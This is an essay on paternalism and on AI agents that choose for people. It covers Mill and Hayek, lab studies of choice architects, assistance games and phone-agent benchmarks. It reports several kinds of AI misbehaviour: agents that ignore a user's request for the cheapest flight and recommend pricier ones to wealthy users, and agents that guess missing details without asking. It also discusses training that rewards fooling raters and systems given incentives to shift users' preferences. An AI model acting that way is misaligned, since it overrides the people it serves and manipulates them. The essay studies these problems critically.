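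Mill's best-known example concerns the means a person chooses. Mill thought that an officer may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The officer doesn't know the man, but he relies on a preference that nearly everyone has. If there is time, a warning is better, because it also suits the rare person who knows the danger and has a reason to cross.

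The patient who asked for surgery after hearing the wrong figure for its side effect is in a similar position. Surgery is a poor means to his own goal, and his doctor can usually solve the problem by telling him the correct figure. If she refused to operate on a well-informed man with a d of 0.05 because she thought he ought to mind the side effect more, she would be choosing his goal for him.

The distinction is less helpful when a person has several goals. Suppose one route is 20 minutes faster than another but has an $8 toll. Even if the driver has told the device that she wants to save both time and money, it can't identify the better route without information about how much she would pay to save 20 minutes. Choosing the faster route would mean deciding that those 20 minutes are worth at least $8 to her. Fuel rules raise the same problem. Officials may present them as a means to cheaper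 driving, but if the rules make cars slower, officials are also deciding how much speed drivers should give up to save money. An outsider can correct someone's means without knowing how she weighs her goals only if the correction takes away little or nothing that she cares about.

### If well-being doesn't depend on preferences

The first premise, that what is best for a person depends on her preferences, is also disputable. Hedonists think that a person's well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants them. Sunstein's criterion is welfare rather than respect for choices, which he thinks usually promotes welfare but sometimes undermines it. He acknowledges that people disagree about what welfare is.

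To choose for someone, a hedonist would need to know how each option would make that person feel, and for how long. Other people can sometimes predict this better than the person herself, as strangers did in the speed-dating experiment. Suppose men who live with the cancer patient's side effect lose only 5% as much happiness as they would lose by dying. If the patient is like them, surgery will bring him more happiness than surveillance, even though his d is 0.40. A hedonist doctor might therefore overrule him without being mistaken about his preferences.

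However, she would have to know that he is like them. If some men never get used to the side effect, an average loss of 5% may include a few losses of 40%, and she can't ask him now which group he will be in. She also has to trust that two men who rate their happiness at 7 out of 10 mean roughly the same thing. So she needs to know his future feelings instead of his preferences, and they may be just as hard to discover.

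An objective-list theorist would need to know what belongs on the list, how much each item counts and how much of each item an option would give this person. Two officials who agree that health and friendship are good for people may still disagree about whether a man would be better off if he stopped drinking with his friends every evening. Even if they agreed on how much friendship is worth, he would know better than they do whether his friendships would survive without the drinking. And if their list includes running one's own life, as many lists do, forcing him to stop would take away one good to give him another.

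On both theories, therefore, a person's preferences don't determine what is good for her. This removes one reason for leaving decisions to her, but it doesn't show that officials know what is good for her.

### What people do when they control someone else's options

In 2009, Rizzo and Whitman predicted that policy-makers who don't know what people want will tend to substitute their own preferences. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people behave in that position. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which options to offer to someone else. Each option consisted of two payments, as in this menu:

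| | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €3 | €10 |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 |

The participants, called choice architects, could remove up to two of the three options. They could also send advice, so they didn't have to remove an option just to express disapproval. They gained nothing from the other person's choice. Removing options also couldn't spare him any effort or temptation, because he ranked all three without knowing which were available and received the available option he had ranked highest.

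Participants deciding for others removed the least patient option in 32.7% of decisions on average, compared with 11.6% for the middle option and 5.1% for the most patient. About 38% of them never removed anything. Those who did generally believed they were helping. They imposed slightly more patience when the first payment was a week away, so they were not simply protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash.

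The researchers compared two explanations. Architects might remove options they find hard to resist themselves, in which case impatient architects would impose more patience. Alternatively, patient architects would impose more because they want others to live up to the architects' own ideals. The results clearly favoured the second explanation. The architects also wrongly expected other people to choose much as they would. A patient architect who removed an impatient option could therefore think she was restricting only a few people, when many more wanted it.

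This doesn't prove the restrictions were harmful. Someone who can borrow €5 from a friend for six months could take the most patient option and end up with €5 today and €10 later, which is better than the €5 and €1 she would get from the least patient one. But someone who can't borrow and needs to buy food tonight may be right to take the €5. The architects usually couldn't know which kind of person they were deciding for. When they did have some information, they used it, imposing much more patience on people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content to be impatient.

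*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested whether people interfere more when the person choosing knows less about the odds. Participants, or "choice architects", could let someone choose between €15 for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20, or impose one of the two. In the first experiment, 300 architects interfered less often the more the chooser knew about the odds. In the second, with 600 architects, 22.0% interfered when the chooser knew nothing about the odds and 7.7% when he knew them exactly. When architects could tell him the odds, about 80% did so.

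Most of these architects behaved roughly as Mill recommended, giving information where they could and leaving informed people alone. But those who thought the chooser's ignorance would lead him towards the option they themselves preferred were 13 percentage points less likely to inform him.

Grossmann also removed the ignorance that the argument against paternalism depends on. The architects learned which option an uninformed chooser would have picked if he had known the odds, so anyone who wanted to help him could give him that option. When he and the architect both preferred the safe €15, 43 of the 54 architects who interfered imposed it. When both preferred the lottery, only 12 of 23 imposed it, and the other 11 gave him something that neither of them preferred. Grossmann suggests that they might have felt responsible if the lottery had paid nothing. These groups are small, but the result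 suggests that people who know someone's preferences don't always act on them.

Both studies used small sums, and most of Grossmann's participants were students. Real officials have more information and time. Still, the architects' behaviour in Cologne predicted which real policies they supported. Light drinkers, for example, were keener than heavy drinkers to raise alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

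### What the argument from ignorance can't show

Outsiders' ignorance of people's preferences doesn't show that people choose well for themselves. If nobody can tell what a smoker really prefers, nobody can tell that smoking is the best choice for him either. Rizzo and Whitman say that an official who doesn't know how people regulate their own behaviour can't conclude that it departs from their preferences, but for the same reason he can't conclude that it matches them. Defending free choice on these grounds also requires Mill's claim that people usually know enough to do better than officials would. That is very likely true of choosing dinner, but much less certain for choosing health insurance.

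The argument from ignorance also doesn't protect people once someone knows their preferences. Hayek wrote that if there were omniscient men, who knew even our future wants, "there would be little case for liberty". Sunstein disagrees, and doubts that Hayek believed it. Suppose the doctor knows for certain that her patient's d is 0.05, and he refuses surgery because he has misread a leaflet and won't listen to her. Surgery would be better for him by 0.035. The argument from ignorance gives her no reason not to operate, but most people would say that she must not operate on a competent adult who refuses.

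The usual reason for opposing paternalism is autonomy, a person's right to run his own life. Hayek made a similar argument elsewhere, writing that coercion "eliminates an individual as a thinking and valuing person" and makes him a tool for someone else's ends. Sunstein notes that this is close to Kant's view that we must never treat people merely as means.

The objection to paternalism from autonomy applies even when the person deciding knows the other's preferences perfectly. If a mother secretly arranged her adult son's life, and always got him the job, flat and friends he would have chosen, he could still object that these decisions were his to make. If his only complaint were that he enjoys making decisions, she could count that enjoyment as part of his utility and let him make a few. The objection from autonomy is that she wrongs him even if he ends up better off by all of his preferences,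 including his preference for making decisions. He would have no such complaint if he had asked her to decide for him. People who accept this objection still disagree about how much harm would justify overriding someone, and learning more about his preferences would not settle that disagreement.

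## AI systems that choose for people

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a flight or ordering groceries. It can compare hundreds of options in seconds, read years of messages and ask questions at any hour. Greater intelligence and more data remove some of the difficulties that doctors, relatives and officials face when they choose for someone else.

### What better prediction can't settle

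A more capable system helps most with facts. It might estimate the cancer patient's risks better than his doctor, or find the dominated health plans on a long menu, without knowing much about anyone's preferences. It can also explain people's options to them. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a form that told people in New York City to appear in court. In one analysis, 47% of recipients didn't turn up, and a clearer form cut missed appearances by 7 percentage points. Some people who seemed to have chosen to skip court had apparently misunderstood the form. When the researchers gave a language model the original form, it produced a clear summary in a few seconds.

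Predicting what people choose is less useful. A film recommender, for example, offers a person what similar people have chosen. Ludwig and colleagues point out that this assumes people choose correctly apart from random errors. Enrolling everyone in a pension by default assumes instead that everyone errs in the same direction. Neither method allows for people who want different things and also make different mistakes.

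A system might predict perfectly that both the cautious buyer and the misinformed buyer will renew their bicycle insurance, although only one of them should. Making the system more intelligent wouldn't solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation.

Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. The system could ask each woman how likely she thinks a theft is, or find an email in which she mentions the risk. A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up many of the assumptions that people use to understand each other. It can then dismiss strange explanations as quickly as a person would, but if a shared assumption is wrong, it may make the same mistake.

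### Learning while helping

In much of the early research on learning preferences from behaviour, the machine only observed the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) has the machine act alongside her, in what researchers now call an assistance game. The person's preferences determine the score for both of them, but only she knows what those preferences are. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have, updates the probabilities as it watches her, and takes the actions with the highest expected utility for her. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for her rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

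The machine learns from what the person does, so the person has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a woman values each paperclip at w and each staple at 1 − w, where w could be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose her w is 0.49. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. The machine would infer only that w is below 0.5, assume the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the machine can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever w is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

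Real users may not think of teaching the machine, and the results can be much worse when they don't. In simulations from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper on solving these games, a person and a robot cooked together without the robot knowing which recipe the person wanted. The researchers gave the robot four models of how the person behaves. Averaged over these models, the pair made the right dish 94% of the time when the simulated person taught the robot and made no mistakes, but 41% of the time when she ignored the robot and sometimes erred. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared score, a machine that takes a teaching person's actions at face value does better than one that wrongly assumes a person is teaching.

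In an assistance game, an AI assistant helps a person without being told the person's goal. For years, researchers solved only small games of this kind, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which the assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard training method failed because most of the assistant's early moves were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' program predicts the person's goal and next actions, and uses these predictions to plan. In tests with a simulated person and houses that weren't in its training data, it raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as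 helpful as an expert human assistant. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

The Minecraft players had an exact plan, and every block was either right or wrong. Many real decisions have neither an exact plan nor a clear right answer. The method also depends on an accurate model of how people behave, which is much easier to build for Minecraft than for choosing a medical treatment.

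### When to act, ask or defer

In an assistance game, the machine can act on its best guess, ask the person a question, or defer by showing her the options and letting her choose.

Suppose an agent shops for a woman to whom the right purchase is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Answering a question costs her 0.5 in time and trouble, and looking through the options herself costs 1.5. The percentages below are invented chances that she ends up with the right item, and each is followed by the expected value after subtracting her trouble:

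| | Act on a guess | Ask a question | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual coffee | 97%: 9.7 | 99%: 9.4 | 99%: 8.4 |
| A train ticket | 60%: 6.0 | 95%: 9.0 | 98%: 8.3 |
| A winter coat | 40%: 4.0 | 60%: 5.5 | 95%: 8.0 |

The agent should buy the coffee without asking. It should ask about the train ticket, because she can easily say when she wants to travel. It should let her choose the coat, because she will recognise one she likes but can't describe it well. If getting the right coffee were worth 100 instead of 10, perhaps because of an allergy, the agent should ask about that too, because asking would be worth 98.5 and guessing only 97.

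Companies usually train AI assistants differently, by rewarding responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because the assistant aims to produce a single response that scores well. This training can also reward an assistant for fooling the people who rate it. In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person it helps, because its score depends on what that person actually prefers.

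### Obeying an instruction or inferring what the person wants

Instructions can be mistaken too. Suppose a commuter's self-driving car offers a fast route and a scenic one. She wants the fast route on 98% of mornings, and she taps the wrong button 5% of the time. In 1,000 mornings, she will tap "scenic" 49 times by mistake and 19 times on purpose. When she taps "scenic", a car that always obeys will be right only 28% of the time, while a car that infers what she wants will take the fast route and be right 72% of the time.

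In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who repeatedly gives a machine orders. They prove that if the machine's assumptions about her are correct, acting on the preferences it infers is never worse on average than always obeying, and is better unless she never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the machine disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When she made more mistakes, disobeying could eventually help more, but the machine took longer to learn.

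A wrong assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the commuter's mother has moved to a house on the scenic route, so the commuter now wants that route on 20% of mornings. In 1,000 mornings, she will tap "scenic" 190 times on purpose and 40 times by mistake. If the car still assumes that she wants it on only 2% of mornings, it will overrule all 230 taps and be wrong 83% of the time.

Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal when the machine's list of things the person might care about was too short. The machine disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the list did much less harm. The machine obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

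They also suggest how a machine could detect that its list is too short. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Similarly, if a patient asked for the drug that the doctor had ruled out for everyone, she could consider whether her own list was too short before assuming he was confused. She might then discover that he dreads check-ups.

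The simulated people made random mistakes, but a real person might always give too little weight to the future, and a machine could take that error for a preference. The model also allows the machine only to obey or disobey, whereas a real car could ask whether the passenger wants the scenic route today. The researchers conclude that machines should err on the side of obedience while their models of people remain unreliable.

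### Phone agents that guess

A good assistant has to notice when it lacks information. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents worked for Jordan Avery, an invented user played by a language model, and could read a log of 3,051 things he had done. If he says, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant he means, but the agent has to ask him for the time and the number of people.

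The table shows results for four of the seven agents. The middle columns give the percentage of Jordan's preferences that each agent got right, with separate figures for preferences it could infer from the log and those it had to ask about.

| | Required actions completed | Right when the log was enough | Right when it had to ask | Necessary information it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
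| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |

Claude Opus 5 did best. It correctly made 69.4% of the decisions that depended on Jordan, but completed only 47.7% of tasks without error. So an agent can be very good at using a phone and still often book the wrong thing.

Some agents recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway, and in other cases they overlooked the gap. For example, when one agent had to book a round trip without being given dates, it accepted the dates the app had already filled in. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, which suggests they respond better to a visible obstacle than to a missing preference.

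More data helped the model Qwen3.8-27B infer preferences, but not ask about the ones it couldn't infer. With the 50 most relevant events from the log, its accuracy on preferences it could infer was 63%, up from 35% with no log. The full log did not improve that accuracy further. Accuracy on preferences the model had to ask about barely changed. With the full log, it asked for only 21% of the necessary information, compared with 34% with no log.

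Telling agents to look for missing information before they started helped more. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85% of the necessary information instead of 26%, and completed 54% of tasks instead of 39%. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, and the share of its requests that obtained new, necessary information fell from 60% to 43%. The test counts every unnecessary question equally, though to a real user an extra question about dinner matters much less than a flight on the wrong day.

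The tasks make guessing look somewhat worse than it would be in daily life, because the researchers chose answers that differed from the apps' defaults where they could. But the test is easier than real life in one way, because Jordan always knows what he wants.

### Why "cheapest" didn't always mean cheapest

Agents also make mistakes when the user has said what she wants. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 AI models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The 32 invented users differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents could look up these details or read the users' emails, and chose from the same 200 options for every user.

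When users made identical requests without mentioning price, eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier people. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. The researchers say they can't tell whether the more expensive recommendations made users worse off. Wealthier people may well prefer more comfortable seats, and a patient preference predictor also predicts a person's preferences from those of similar people.

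The results are harder to defend for users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely told wealthy users about a cheaper flight or said they had weighed price against anything else.

The users had stated their preferences, and the same model found cheap flights for poorer users, so neither ignorance of preferences nor lack of ability can explain the $208 gap. The researchers suggest that the model may have interpreted "cheapest" in light of what the user could afford. If so, it resembles the car that overrules the commuter, because it acted on a wrong inference about the user instead of following her instruction.

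A wealthy user might conceivably mean "the cheapest flight that isn't unpleasant", but an agent that suspects this can ask her or show her both flights. Users can also prevent most of the problem by being more precise. Setting a maximum price nearly closed the gap for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Hiding information about the user's finances also removed most of the difference in flight prices, but hiding other information didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see users' employment, for example, the gap in insurance prices grew from $122 to $171 a month. Limiting how many emails an agent could open could also widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open them all, perhaps because the agents tended to open the emails about money first.

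The users and emails were invented, and each experiment involved a single request. A real person who noticed that there was a cheaper flight could reject the expensive one and tell the agent to try again.

### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) is more hopeful about AI. *Brave New World?* describes "choice engines", which recommend options after people provide some information about themselves and what they want. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. The engine could suggest a few models, or just the one it rates best for her. Governments could authorise or require such tools.

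He mainly argues that people differ, so a policy that treats everyone alike will help some and hurt others. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already control what they eat than on those who struggle to. In one study, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A choice engine could give each person only the help that suits her. This could avoid the problem with the chocolate tax, which corrected the choices of present-biased buyers at everyone else's expense.

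Sunstein says it might be hard to find the right pension plan for a cautious 50-year-old man with two children and a salary of $150,000, but that one can at least rule out many plans. An engine could do this reliably by leaving out dominated plans, as the outsider did with health insurance.

To correct people's biases, an AI choice engine also has to judge the reasons they give for their choices. For example, a buyer might turn down a car that costs $800 extra but would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years. Unlike an official who writes fuel rules, the engine can ask her why. But it still has to decide whether to believe her answer, and Sunstein and his critics disagreed on that question.

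In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects choice engines with Mill's and Hayek's arguments for freedom. He argues that engines can preserve freedom of choice through personalisation, but warns that self-interested designers could use them to manipulate people. Brendan McCord replies in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that even an honestly designed engine is a threat. It has to classify which of a person's choices reflect biases and which reflect preferences, so it sets the standard by which it then assesses her. Each time she accepts a recommendation, her tastes may move a little closer to the engine's model of her. Eventually she may agree with everything it recommends, and her agreement will no longer be good evidence that the model was right.

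McCord also argues that people develop judgement by choosing, as Mill thought, and will lose it if a machine chooses for them. He cites a study in which students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on a later exam without it. But those students were trying to learn, and few people need practice at choosing printer paper. The study also doesn't show that someone who lets an engine pick it for her will become worse at choosing a career. His argument is more convincing for decisions that help people work out what matters to them.

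Ludwig and colleagues propose using AI as a "thought partner" that helps people make the choice they would make after carefully considering all the available information. They base this on a savings programme in which employees discussed their goals with an adviser. Of those who did, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% arranged to start at their next pay rise and 16% decided not to raise them, so a single default would have suited only some of them.

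The researchers suggest testing such a tool by offering some users further information and suggestions. People who have already considered their choice carefully should be less likely to change it. But a stubborn person would also keep their choice without having considered it, and someone who trusts the tool too much might change a good choice because the tool suggested another.

### Systems that change what people want

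McCord's point about drifting tastes is a version of a more general problem, which is that an AI system can affect the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more.

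Suppose showing them to Bob is worth −100 to him the first time and +100 each time after that, and leaving him alone is worth 0. A system that adds up his satisfaction as he experiences it will get a total of 0 from two showings, 100 from three and 800 from ten, so it will convert him even though he would have objected at the start.

The system could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences and leave him alone. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot that did the same might encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when treatment began, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

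Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including a person's preferences at each moment and their initial preferences. Each either rewards the AI system for influencing people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

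A more detailed record of Bob's preferences wouldn't solve the problem. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads his first piano lessons and later loves playing, and most people would be glad his teacher persisted. To tell Bob's case from the piano student's, one has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

The cancer patient's d is 0.40, so surveillance is worth 0.86 to him. If a persuasive system convinced him that the side effect was hardly a problem and his d fell to 0.05, surgery would be worth 0.93. A system that aimed for the higher number would have a reason to persuade him, whether or not what it told him was true. Greater intelligence makes this problem worse. The doctor could also persuade him, but a system that talks to him every day and learns which arguments move him might be much better at it.

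Recent theory often sets aside the possibility that an assistant changes the preferences of the person it helps. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter them. That is reasonable for someone whose taste in food changes with the seasons, but not for someone whose tastes change because of what the assistant chooses.

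### Which decisions to hand over

Some decisions are safer to delegate than others. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose delegating more when people can state their preferences in advance, when a machine can check whether the result is good, and when a mistake would be minor or easy to reverse. The authors work at Spotify, and they offer the proposal as a rule of thumb that nobody has yet tested. They rate several examples:

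| | Preferences explicit | Result checkable | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Birthday present for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

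The ratings mostly agree with the shopping example, in which the agent should buy the coffee on its own but leave the coat to the customer. However, a person may think she has been explicit when she hasn't. She may ask an agent to book a round trip without realizing that she left out the dates, and in the iPhone tests the agent didn't detect the omission.

A checkable result protects the user only if someone checks it. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended expensive flights to wealthy users who asked for the cheapest one, even though that request is explicit, easy to verify and fairly low in stakes. A separate program could catch this by comparing the agent's choice with the lowest price on the list, but no program could check in the same way whether a couple will enjoy their honeymoon.

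Health insurance seems poorly suited to medium to high delegation, since a bad plan can cost a family thousands of dollars. But an agent could still handle part of the decision. It could remove the dominated plans itself, then ask the family how large a bill they could afford in January and whether they need a particular hospital. Similarly, an agent could work out the cancer patient's threshold of 1/6 and explain the risks to him. He should still decide whether to have the operation, because he can't reverse it and no program can check his answer about how much he would mind the side effect.
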